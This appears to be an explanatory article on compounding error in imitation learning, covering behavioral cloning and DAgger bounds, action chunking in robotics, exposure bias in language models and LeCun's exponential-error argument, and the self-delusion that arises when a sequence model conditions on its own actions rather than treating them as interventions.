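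Interaction can still help a lot in particular problems. In one example from Foster and colleagues, the expert's first move follows a complicated random pattern, but a poor first move is easy to correct on the next one. A clone has to learn the whole pattern, while DAgger needs to learn only the correction. In another example, a state that the expert never visits would reveal which policy the expert is following. A learner benefits only if it deliberately goes to that state, which DAgger does not do. Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived, but they show that interaction can have benefits unrelated to the length of the task.

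Foster and colleagues also tested the bound's main prediction by varying the length of two tasks from 50 to 500 steps. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure walks by moving six joints. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the policy sees the screen and chooses among nine actions. The expert in each task was a trained neural network that always took its preferred action. The imitator was the same kind of network with new random weights, so the policies it could learn included the expert's. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average was the same at every length. The imitator's regret then hardly depended on length in Walker2d, and in BeamRider it stayed flat or fell, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples.

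The result was different for a text task, in which a small language model learned from another to close sequences of three kinds of brackets in the right order. With the number of demonstrations fixed, regret rose with sequence length. Foster and colleagues explain that longer sequences require a more complex policy, so log|Π| is no longer constant. In support, they found that a rough measure of the expert network's complexity, based on the size of its weights, also rose with length. This fits the theory, but it means that regret can grow with length even when the policy shares weights across steps. In all these experiments, the imitator also had the same architecture as the expert, an advantage that a robot copying a person doesn't have.

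### When no candidate matches the expert

Rohatgi and colleagues studied the case where the candidates do not include the expert, for instance because a small model is learning from a large one. They show that if the best candidate's trajectories are at a squared Hellinger distance d from the expert's, ordinary next-token prediction can choose a model whose distance is about Td, even with unlimited data.

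Training can prefer a model that fails on far more prompts, as a simple example shows. An expert always writes the same correct answer to each prompt, and training chooses between two models. Model A is perfect except on one prompt in 1,000, where it gives each correct token a probability of only 1/2. Model B gets the first token wrong half the time on every prompt but makes no other errors. Model A fails on about 0.1% of prompts and model B on 50%. But the training loss adds up over tokens. If answers are T tokens long, model A's loss is T log 2 on each of its rare bad prompts, which averages (T/1,000) log 2 over all prompts. Model B's loss is log 2 on every prompt, so training prefers model B when answers are longer than 1,000 tokens.

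Rohatgi and colleagues prove a bound for the case where every candidate gives each action at least 1/W of the probability that the expert gives it. For a fixed level of confidence, the trained model's distance from the expert is then at most about T log W times the best candidate's, plus an error that shrinks with more data. Without this condition, next-token prediction can fail completely, because a good candidate that gives zero probability to even one token in the data has infinite loss and is not selected.

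The recordings contain enough information to avoid this growth. Rohatgi and colleagues describe an estimator that compares candidates on whole trajectories and caps how much any one trajectory can count. Apart from error due to limited data, the chosen candidate's distance from the expert stays within a constant factor of the best candidate's, however long the trajectories are. But the estimator has to find the candidate that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for large models. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor even for simple linear sequence models.

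Interaction alone doesn't solve the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in some problems, any method that fits the steps one after another does worse than the best candidate by a factor proportional to T. This includes forward training, the interactive method that trains a new policy for each step. But the proof assumes separate parameters for each step, and in its example the best candidate's distance from the expert is only 2⁻ᵀ. Even T times that distance is negligible for long tasks, so the theorem doesn't show that this factor matters at realistic error levels.

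### Continuous actions

Continuous actions, such as steering angles and joint movements, cause a different difficulty. Foster and colleagues' argument counts any difference from the expert as a disagreement, so steering by 2.001 degrees instead of 2 counts as much as steering into a wall. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a clone can learn a smooth function to within 1/n and still practically never match it exactly. The probability ρ is then 1, and the bound does not rule out complete failure. A useful analysis has to determine whether small differences shrink or grow during a run.

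Simchowitz and colleagues prove that they can grow exponentially even in a system that looks safe. Their main theorem has these conditions:

- The environment is smooth and deterministic, and the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, both when nobody controls the system and when the expert does.
- The expert is also smooth and deterministic.
- The learner has only the demonstrations and does not know how the environment responds to actions.
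- The learner's policy responds smoothly to the current state alone, and any random noise in its actions has the same distribution in every state.

For some problems of this kind, the clone's error when it acts for T steps is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the error a learner can achieve on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The theorem covers every algorithm that learns from demonstrations alone, including those that are given the reward.

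The proof uses two possible worlds that produce identical demonstrations. The demonstrations never show a deviation in one particular direction, so the clone has to guess the strength, a, of its response to one. In one version of the example, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.4 + a in world 1 and by −0.9 + a in world 2. To shrink the deviation, a must be below −0.4 in world 1 but above −0.1 in world 2. No value of a satisfies both conditions, so the clone makes deviations grow in at least one world. Doing nothing would be safe in both, because an internal coupling keeps the uncontrolled system steady. But the expert's recorded actions cancel that coupling, so a clone that copies them cancels it too.

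If the uncontrolled system is unstable and has enough dimensions, the error can grow like 2ᵀ whatever kind of policy the learner returns. But plain cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert keeps the system stable, the demonstrations are spread smoothly enough around the expert's usual path, and the clone is smooth and fits the data closely. Random noise in the expert's actions can produce this spread, which supports DART's approach of disturbing the demonstrator. A learner that knew the dynamics could also avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable, and trying out actions is one way to learn the dynamics. These theorems describe worst cases. In Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, the clones did not get worse with length.

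Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their difficult but stable system. As training continued, the clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but it performed worse when it controlled the system. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies. Of these policies, those that carried out several actions before observing the state again did best, and their errors did not grow exponentially.

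### Why robots commit to several actions at once

Robotics researchers call this practice action chunking. A policy predicts a sequence of actions from its current view, carries out all or part of it without looking again, then predicts the next sequence. Nearly every large project to train robot policies has used chunking since 2023, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026). It is surprising that chunking helps, because a robot that ignores its cameras for up to a second can't correct its mistakes during that time.

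Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that chunking helps mainly because human experts act on more history than the policy sees. The usual explanation is that chunking reduces compounding error, since the policy makes fewer decisions and has fewer chances to react badly to its own mistakes. Lazzati and colleagues give an example of an expert using history in a drawer-opening task, where the demonstrator paused for several steps after reaching the handle. A policy that sees a single image can't tell whether the pause has just begun or is nearly over, so at each step it can only wait with some probability and otherwise pull. A chunk can contain the whole pause. An expert that keeps count is not Markovian, meaning that its actions depend on more than the current situation. A policy that sees one or two images can't represent such an expert,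 so this is another case in which the candidates do not include the expert.

Zeng and colleagues trained policies that saw two frames and predicted 15 actions, and varied how many of those actions the robot carried out before looking again. In their main simulated task, a robot arm picks up a table leg and screws it into a tabletop. With human demonstrations, the robot succeeded most often when it carried out an intermediate number of actions. With a Markovian scripted expert, which used only the current and previous states, it did best when it looked again after every action. The team then changed the script to include pauses of hidden length, repeated alignment movements and hidden changes of target, and the robot again did best by carrying out more actions before looking. Human and Markovian experts differed in the same way on three other simulated tasks.

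They next tested whether compounding error could explain the pattern. If it did, more data or expert corrections should have made short commitments work best. With only 100 demonstrations, even policies trained on the Markovian expert did best when they executed four actions at a time, so compounding error probably mattered there. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the best number of actions changed only slightly. Three rounds of HG-DAgger, each adding 40 corrections to policies trained on 200 demonstrations, also shifted it slightly for the Markovian expert, but not noticeably for the history-dependent one. The corrections mainly fixed failures such as missed insertions. Policies trained on the history-dependent expert sometimes lined up the table leg again and again without moving on to the next step. The corrections could not fix this because they came from an expert with the same hidden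 counts.

Policies that saw more past frames did better. With 1,000 demonstrations from the history-dependent script, the best policies saw 12 to 20 frames, carried out fewer than four actions at a time and succeeded in 93.2% of runs, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. Zeng and colleagues also tested two real tasks, shaking a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag, with 20 trials of each. Policies that saw eight frames and carried out two actions at a time succeeded in 90% of pill trials and 85% of paper trials. The best two-frame policies succeeded in 75% and 80%. These differences are small for so few trials, and policies with 12 frames did worse than those with eight.

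Lazzati and colleagues agree that history matters but find that it explains only part of the benefit. They tested "delayed" policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an image from several steps earlier. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, ordinary single-step policies succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunking policies 89.2% and delayed policies 94.0%, so the improvement did not require committing to a sequence. A delayed policy can also reproduce a pause. But across the 90 tasks, chunking's advantage was largely unrelated to how much better a delayed policy predicted the demonstrator. Lazzati and colleagues attribute part of the remaining benefit to reduced compounding error, because an older image was taken when fewer of the policy's own errors had built up. They prove that delay and chunking have the same worst-case bound on error growth in smooth, deterministic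 systems.

On Robomimic, another set of simulated tasks, delay alone did not match chunking. On its tool-hanging task, single-step policies succeeded 28.0% of the time, delayed policies 51.6% and chunking policies 75.2%. Choosing a random delay at every step raised the delayed policies' success rate to 71.8%. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunking policy also works like an ensemble, a group of models whose errors partly cancel, because it learns to predict each action from many different earlier images. Random delays also matched chunking on three real-robot tasks. These experiments used 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies did worse than chunking ones, so committing to short sequences seems to matter at high speeds.

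The amount of data may partly explain the disagreement. Libero has 50 demonstrations per task, fewer than the 100 at which Zeng and colleagues still saw a clear effect of compounding error. Their tests of more data and HG-DAgger covered only the furniture task. Those tests measured which length of commitment was best, so they show that compounding error was not the main reason for chunking on that task, but they don't show that compounding error was harmless.

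### When interaction helps

The value of letting the learner act, or query the expert, depends on what makes the demonstrations insufficient:

| Setting | Result with demonstrations alone | Does interaction help? |
|---|---|---|
| Small discrete problem, separate rule for each step, mistakes can't be undone | Regret can grow with T² | Not in the worst case, because a run is effectively over after the first mistake |
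| Same, but mistakes are recoverable | Regret can still grow with T² | Yes. Regret grows with uT, because the learner can practice corrections |
| Deterministic expert among the candidates, parameters shared across steps | Regret is at most proportional to R log\|Π\|/n | Not in general. It can help if the expert is hard to copy but its corrections are easy to learn |
| Same, but the expert acts partly at random | Regret falls only with 1/√n | Not in the worst case, because interactive learners face the same limit |
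| No candidate matches the expert | Next-token prediction can do worse than the best candidate by a factor that grows with T | Not by itself, because forward training can suffer the same growth |
| Continuous actions, unknown dynamics, narrow demonstrations | Errors can grow exponentially | It can, by revealing the dynamics. Noise in the demonstrations can also help |
| Expert uses history that the policy can't see | The policy may repeat or abandon steps; chunking reduces this | Little in the one task tested, because the corrections depended on the same unseen history. A longer context helped more |

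## Does exposure bias spoil the text that language models generate?

Language models usually learn by teacher forcing, which means that in training they predict each word from the original author's preceding words, never from their own. In 2015, two groups warned that this could spoil generated text. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) argued that early mistakes could quickly lead to more. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named the problem exposure bias.

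### Scheduled sampling

Bengio and colleagues wanted the model to practice on its own words. Their method, scheduled sampling, works through each training sentence from left to right:

1. Before each prediction, flip a weighted coin. With probability q, show the model the true previous word. Otherwise, show it a word sampled from its own prediction for that position.
2. Train the model to predict the next word of the original sentence, whatever words it has just seen.
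3. Lower q as training goes on. At the start q is 1, which is ordinary teacher forcing. Near the end, the model sees mostly its own words.

The team tested this on image captions, using BLEU-4, a score out of 100 that measures overlap with captions written by people. Scheduled sampling raised the score from 28.8 to 30.6, and the team's entry won a captioning competition that year. A model that was fed only its own words from the start of training scored 11.2. Replacing true words with random words from the dictionary gave 29.2, so a small part of the gain may have come from noise rather than from training on the model's own mistakes.

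Scheduled sampling resembles DAgger, but it has no expert to label the new situations. It still trains the model to predict the next word of the original sentence, which may no longer fit. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of a model that has written "I took a walk" when the original was "I took a long walk". The fifth word of the original is "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" twice. Their method, MIXER, is a form of reinforcement learning. It starts with a teacher-forced model, gradually lets the model write more of the text itself, and scores the finished text by its overlap with a reference. MIXER did better than teacher forcing and scheduled sampling on summarization, translation and captioning.

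### A two-word counterexample

Huszár (2015) proved in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that these ill-fitting targets make scheduled sampling teach the wrong probabilities, even to a perfectly flexible model with unlimited data.

Suppose half of all texts are "New York" and the other half are "Los Angeles". A correct model picks either first word half the time and then always adds the matching second word. Now suppose scheduled sampling replaces the true first word with the model's own sample, "New". The sample doesn't depend on the original text, which is equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles". The target is therefore "Angeles" half the time. Averaging over the cases with and without a replacement, the model learns

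P(York | New) = q + (1 − q)/2.

With q = 1, this is 100%, as it should be. With q = 0.5, it is 75%, so a quarter of the model's texts are "New Angeles" or "Los York". As q approaches 0, it falls to 50%, and the model copes well with a mistake in the first word only because its second word no longer depends on the first. Huszár shows more generally that the best solution in this limit is P(x₁)P(x₂), the product of the two words' separate frequencies, instead of their true joint probability P(x₁, x₂).

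Huszár suspected that the method had worked for captions because training stopped before the model reached this solution. The objection also matters less when the input largely determines the output. Bengio and colleagues found that the method also raised accuracy on grammatical parsing, from 86.5 to 88.1 out of 100. Most sentences have only one correct parse, so the model can infer the next symbol from the sentence even if the previous symbol is wrong.

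Huszár also suggested that bad generated text may come from maximum likelihood training itself rather than exposure bias. This training penalizes a model heavily for giving real text a very low probability, but much less for giving some probability to nonsense. A model too limited to match real text will therefore spread its probability too widely and sometimes write things nobody would. If he is right, having the model practice on its own output does not address the cause.

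### Shuffled and random prefixes

Researchers proposed many remedies over the next few years, but few measured how much harm exposure bias did. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, reasoned that if a model's own words lead it into errors, it should write much better after a passage of real text than after its own. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in most current language models, on Wikipedia articles and had it continue real passages, its own passages, real passages with the words shuffled, and strings of random words.

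The model's continuations of real and model-written passages looked about equally good. After shuffled words, the model still wrote fairly good sentences, and even after random words its output had some basic grammar. Tianxing He and colleagues called this "self-recovery".

In one test of exposure bias, researchers gave a language model a 20-word prompt followed by a passage of 20 to 60 words, then scored the next 20 words it wrote. Replacing a passage the model had written itself with real text improved the scores by less than 1%, and longer passages made little difference. Real passages gave BLEU scores 6% to 10% higher than shuffled ones, but this gap shrank as the model wrote more words after the shuffled passage.

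These scores don't show whether a continuation fits the passage before it. In a second test, He and colleagues therefore used a large model in place of the human writer, which gave them the exact probability of every next word. They trained a smaller model on the large model's text and measured how far its probabilities differed from the large model's. The difference was at most 3% greater after the small model's own text than after the large model's, but almost 90% greater after shuffled text. Human raters scored continuations of real passages only about 1% higher for quality and about 3% higher for consistency with the passage than continuations of model-written ones, with no clear trend as passages got longer.

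He et al. point out that a model that ignored all previous words would easily pass their tests, so passing doesn't mean that the text is good. Their passages were also short, at most about 100 words.

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, questioned whether teacher forcing was a mistake. Teacher forcing maximizes a sum of log-probabilities that equals the log-probability of the whole text, so it is what maximum likelihood requires. Schmidt concluded that exposure bias is a failure to generalize to sentences outside the training data, and that the proposed remedies help mainly by preventing overfitting.

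Schmidt compared several remedies on a million sentences from books. An ordinary language model had an average loss of 53.01 per test sentence, and scheduled sampling lowered this to 52.90. His own method reached 52.54, but it also used a hidden variable to represent each sentence, and a model with that variable and no remedy reached 52.66. The remedies therefore made little difference to the loss. But this loss is also calculated using the true previous words, so it doesn't measure whether the remedies improved generated text. Schmidt called for human ratings to find out.

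### Measuring accumulation with the imitation bound

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* came to a different conclusion in 2022. It defined exposure bias using the bounds from imitation learning. If a model's average error per token on real text is ε and errors don't accumulate, its total error over T tokens of its own text should be about Tε. The study reports the percentage by which the actual total exceeds Tε.

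The model was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. A copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia served as the expert, and the error was the average of log(expert's probability / model's probability) over the expert's next tokens. The model continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens, up to a total length of 512 tokens. The percentage of excess error rose roughly in proportion to length, so the total error rose more than proportionally.

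The excess was 39% when the program sampled each token from the model's probabilities, 61% when it always took the most likely token, and 70% when it used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and looks for the most probable one. When the program always took the most likely token, about 90% of four-token sequences were repeats, compared with 19% for sampling and 3% for human text. The study presents this as evidence that accumulated error makes text worse. But the most likely token may often be a repeat even without accumulated error, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of accumulation from that of the selection rule.

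The study also explains why standard tests can miss the problem. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts real text, had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token on real text, but only 0.40 with the error per token on generated text.

The results differ from those of He and colleagues partly because the studies measured different things. He and colleagues compared performance at particular points, after passages of up to about 100 words, while the later study added up errors over as many as 512 tokens. Its measure also has no upper limit, so a few tokens to which the model gives almost no probability can dominate the total, whereas He and colleagues used distances with a fixed maximum. The later study also relies on a GPT-2 model to score strange or repetitive text, which may be as unfamiliar to GPT-2 as to the model being evaluated. Even so, an excess of 70% is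 far below the worst case, in which errors grow as T²ε and the total for 512 tokens is 512 times Tε, instead of 1.7 times.

*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) also found a harmful effect in a model that answers questions about images. The study added up the differences between a student model and its teacher over responses of more than 100 tokens. The total was higher when the student continued its own text, and the gap widened with length. But the gap between running totals would widen even if every token were worse by the same amount, so this doesn't show that the error per token keeps rising.

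### LeCun's exponential argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the more sweeping argument in 2023 that models that write one token at a time are doomed. In his argument, each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of T tokens is still correct with probability (1 − e)^T. If e is 1%, this is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. Training can lower e, but unless e reaches zero, long enough answers will almost always be wrong. LeCun repeated his conclusion in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

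The formula depends on two assumptions:

- Every token has the same chance of an error, independently of the others.
- No later token can correct an error.

LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. The formula also leaves out exposure bias, because e stays the same after a mistake.

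The same formula can support a more optimistic conclusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how long a task can be before the success rate falls to 50%. If p = 1 − e is the probability of getting a step right, this length is

T = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

Under LeCun's assumptions, a model that gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps without error. With p = 0.999, the task can be about 693 steps long. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would look minor on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only for this calculation. In their experiments, accuracy per step fell during long tasks, partly because the models' earlier errors were still in the context. They also note that models may correct mistakes.

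The result can be very different if a model can correct its errors. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a model in which the text can go off track and come back. Suppose that at each token, text that is on track has a 1% chance of going off, and text that is off track has a 10% chance of returning. The chance of being on track then levels off at about 91%, however long the text gets. With the same 1% error rate, LeCun's formula gives a 0.1% chance of success after 700 tokens. Miranda's proposal is still untested, and these rates are only an illustration, but language models do sometimes correct themselves. A participant in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets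 longer. Software that checks proofs or runs code can also reveal mistakes to the model.

### Models that work for days

Current models complete tasks much longer than a few hundred tokens. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "50% time horizon", the time a human expert would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR published new measurements that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report on the update, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon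 doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026).

If such a task takes 100,000 tokens, then under LeCun's formula a model can succeed at least half the time only if no more than about one token in 144,000 contains a fatal error. Models may make fatal errors that rarely, but they also run their code, read the error messages and fix bugs that the formula counts as failures. These models have also been trained with reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show that imitation alone would be enough.

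ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that systematic errors in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If the 12-hour horizon were too high by that factor, the corrected figure would still be more than five hours.

The time a task takes people is also a poor substitute for a count of its steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. If every minute of human work carried the same independent risk of failure, the 30-minute tasks would be clearly harder. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. But the study compared different tasks,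 so it doesn't directly test what happens as a single task gets longer.

### Which tokens matter

LeCun's formula also treats every token as equally risky. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most errors that matter occur at a few "key" tokens, such as factual claims, logical connectives and changes of topic. Grammar and the surrounding words largely determine the rest. If k of the T tokens are key, they estimate the probability of a correct answer as

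(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(T − k),

where e_key is the error rate for key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate for the others. They cite measurements by Fang and colleagues in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. How well a model predicted those tokens was closely related to its performance on other tasks, with a correlation of −0.96 between perplexity and performance. For the remaining tokens the correlation was close to zero.

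If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens, a 1% error rate on those tokens and none on the others would give it a 40% chance of success, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate. But if key tokens always make up 9% of the text, the chance still falls exponentially with length, only about 11 times more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing once the main decisions are made. The 9% figure doesn't establish this, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and the error rates on key and other tokens together on one benchmark.

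They also expect different errors to have different effects. A wrong synonym usually does no harm, but after a wrong factual claim, the model may write more sentences consistent with that claim, producing text that is fluent but false. The tests by He and colleagues could easily miss this failure because they used shuffled and random passages, which disrupt word order and grammar, rather than passages where a plausible false claim replaced a true one.

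## How can a model mistake its own actions for evidence about the world?

People usually have some reason to believe the factual claims they write, so a language model trained on their text learns that such claims are probably true. It may then treat a claim it has just made up as probably true. This is self-delusion, the same error the driving policy made when it treated its own braking as evidence of a radio warning.

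In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008), Ortega and Braun, who were designing controllers for unknown environments, traced this kind of error to a failure to distinguish seeing an action from choosing one. They gave a shorter account in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009), and both papers appeared in print in 2010. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues applied the argument to large sequence models, including language models.

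### The two-box game

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the error with a game. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two closed boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and opens it. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The location of the prize is therefore a hidden cause of the expert's choice.

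A model trained on many such records learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. No model could predict this expert better without knowing where the prize is. When the model plays the game itself, it picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although its real chance is one half.

The mathematics is short. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that the player opens. If the model opens box 1 and treats this as evidence, Bayes' rule gives

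P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1,

because the expert always opens box 1 if the prize is there and never opens it otherwise. To predict the result, the model averages over the two possible locations:

P(prize | a = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

But the model's choice did not depend on where the prize was, so each location should keep its original probability of one half. Writing do(a) for an action that the player sets without knowing θ, the correct prediction is

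P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

This also happens when the expert is imperfect. If the expert finds the prize 80% of the time, the model will predict a prize with probability 80% but still find one only half the time. The error disappears only if the expert's choices give no information about where the prize is.

In this game, the model's false certainty lasts only until the box is opened, because finding a frog shows for certain where the prize was. The false certainty would still do harm if the model had to decide how much to bet before the box was opened.

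### Conditioning and intervening

The do notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) explains it with his example of a lawn sprinkler. The season affects both the rain and how long the sprinkler runs. If the sprinkler runs mostly in the dry season, someone who sees it running can infer that rain is unlikely, which is an inference by conditioning. Turning the sprinkler on by hand is an intervention, so the fact that it is running is then no evidence about the season.

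A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. In the two-box game, one arrow runs from the prize's location to the expert's choice, a second from the location to what the expert finds, and a third from the choice to what the expert finds. The graph divides the probability of a whole game into one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

P(θ, a, o) = P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a),

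where o is what the player finds. An intervention deletes the arrows that point to the action. Here that removes the middle factor, because the expert's knowledge no longer determines which box the player opens. After an action and its result, the two ways of updating the probability of θ are:

| | Probability of θ after action a and result o |
|---|---|
| Conditioning | P(θ \| a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a \| θ) × P(o \| θ, a) |
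| Intervening | P(θ \| do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o \| θ, a) |

The sign ∝ means the values need rescaling to add up to 1. The two rules differ only in the factor P(a | θ), which measures how strongly an expert's action points to the hidden cause. That factor belongs in the calculation only when the expert, rather than the model, acts.

The model's action still appears in the last factor of both rules, because a prize in box 1 means something different from a prize in box 2. The model therefore can't just delete its actions from the record. Ortega and Braun illustrate this with a statistician who sees one number from an unknown source and uses her model to simulate the next. She would not revise her model because of a number it had produced. But if the source then takes her number and returns a third that depends on it, she needs her own number to interpret the third. She therefore has to keep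 her number in the calculation as a value she set herself.

According to Ortega and Braun, almost no existing adaptive control method faces this problem. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model of the world usually covers only what happens after each action. The agent chooses its actions from outside that model, so the factor P(a | θ) never enters the calculation. It does enter when one model learns to predict both actions and observations, as a language model does.

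### A slot machine with five arms

Noisy feedback can make self-delusion last much longer than in the two-box game. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a "bandit", a slot machine with several arms. In their example, one of five arms, chosen uniformly at random, pays out 75% of the time, and the other four pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that has learned these probabilities then plays without being told which arm is best.

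Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. An expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best arm, and a loss is one-third as likely. Conditioning uses both facts and so multiplies the odds on arm 3 by 6 × 1/3 = 2. Intervening uses only the loss and multiplies the odds by 1/3. The probability that arm 3 is the best changes as follows:

| | At the start | After one loss on arm 3 | After two losses on arm 3 |
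|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Intervening | 0.20 | 0.077 | 0.027 |

The first row would be correct for someone watching the expert. An expert who pulls arm 3 twice and loses both times probably has a good reason to pull it. The model had no such reason, yet it grows more confident in arm 3 with each losing pull. After two losses, it pulls arm 3 again with probability 0.35 if it conditions on its own actions, and 0.11 if it treats them as interventions.

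Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each rule, in which arm 1 is the best. With conditioning, the model chose arm 3 for 19 of the 20 pulls in the first run and won only five times. It settled on arm 1 in the second run and mostly pulled arm 2 in the third. With intervening, it tried several arms in every run and then moved to arm 1. Over the last five pulls of each run, 15 in total, it chose arm 1 all but once.

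These runs illustrate the argument well, but they don't quite match the stated probabilities. A model that was certain about arm 3 would still pull it only 60% of the time, as the expert would, so the chance of pulling it 18 times in a row, as in the first run, would be about one in 10,000. The simulation may have used a more consistent expert.

An earlier simulation by Ortega and Braun supports the same conclusion. An agent had to work out which of two possible worlds it was in. Each of the expert's actions gave odds of 9 to 1, while each observation gave odds of only 1.5 to 1. The agent that treated its own actions as evidence became certain of the right world in some runs and of the wrong one in others. The agent that treated its actions as interventions, and so learned only from its observations, always settled on the right one.

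In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a similar five-armed game for 2,000 pulls, with 100 trials of each setting. They varied how often the expert pulled a wrong arm and how often the feedback was misleading. In some settings the conditioning player eventually matched the expert. In others it kept pulling the first arm it had tried, so it succeeded in only one game in five. A small change in either rate could switch the outcome. The intervening player matched the expert in every setting except those where the feedback was pure noise.

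Both players in this test used the expert's exact probabilities and differed only in whether they included P(a | θ). The conditioning player therefore can't have failed because of too little data or a poor fit.

Suppose a conditioning model is almost certain that arm 3 is best, but the best arm is actually arm 1. In the game from Ortega and colleagues, it pulls arm 3 60% of the time and arm 1 10% of the time. In a typical round, the false evidence from its own pulls multiplies the odds of arm 3 over arm 1 by about 2.4, while the wins and losses multiply them by about 0.7. The combined factor is about 1.7, so the model grows more certain of the wrong arm. If the best arm paid out 90% of the time and the others 10%, the wins and losses would multiply the odds by about 0.3. The combined factor would then be about 0.7, and the model would eventually abandon arm 3. The long-run result changes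 suddenly between failure and success because it depends on whether the combined factor is above or below 1.

A less reliable expert also reduces the problem, because the conditioning player then treats each pull as weaker evidence about the best arm. Swamy and colleagues found that this player succeeded over a wider range of feedback settings when the expert made more mistakes.

### Why the correct rule explores

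To choose its next action, a model that intervenes averages the expert's policy over all possible hidden causes:

P(next action a) = Σ P(a | θ) × P(θ | its past actions as interventions, their results),

where the sum runs over the values of θ. In the bandit, it can get the same result in three steps:

1. Pick one arm at random as the supposed best, using the current probabilities.
2. Act as the expert would if that arm really were the best.
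3. Observe the result, update the probabilities with the intervening rule, and repeat.

This procedure is Thompson sampling, a standard way to learn by trial and error. At first the probabilities are spread over all five arms, so the model tries different ones. As results come in, step 1 picks the true best arm more and more often. The model therefore explores without a separate rule or reward for doing so, even though the expert knew the best arm from the start and never needed to explore.

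Ortega and Braun tested Thompson sampling on bandits with ten arms, each with a random payout rate, and an expert that always pulled the best one. They ran 1,000 games of 1,000 pulls. Thompson sampling won less in the early rounds than Gittins indices, a method that calculates in advance how much each arm is worth trying, but did as well in the long run. The Gittins calculation took several hours, while Thompson sampling needed no preparation. A simpler strategy, which usually pulled the arm that looked best and occasionally a random one, found the best arm only about 60% of the time.

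Thompson sampling doesn't always discover the hidden cause. Ortega and Braun prove that the model's behavior converges to the right expert's under two main conditions, for a finite number of possible worlds:

- The strength of the accumulated evidence must not vary too much from run to run.
- If two worlds look the same to someone following the right policy for one of them, the same policy must be right for both.

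Without the second condition, an agent might stay forever in a region where two possible worlds look identical and never learn that it should act differently.

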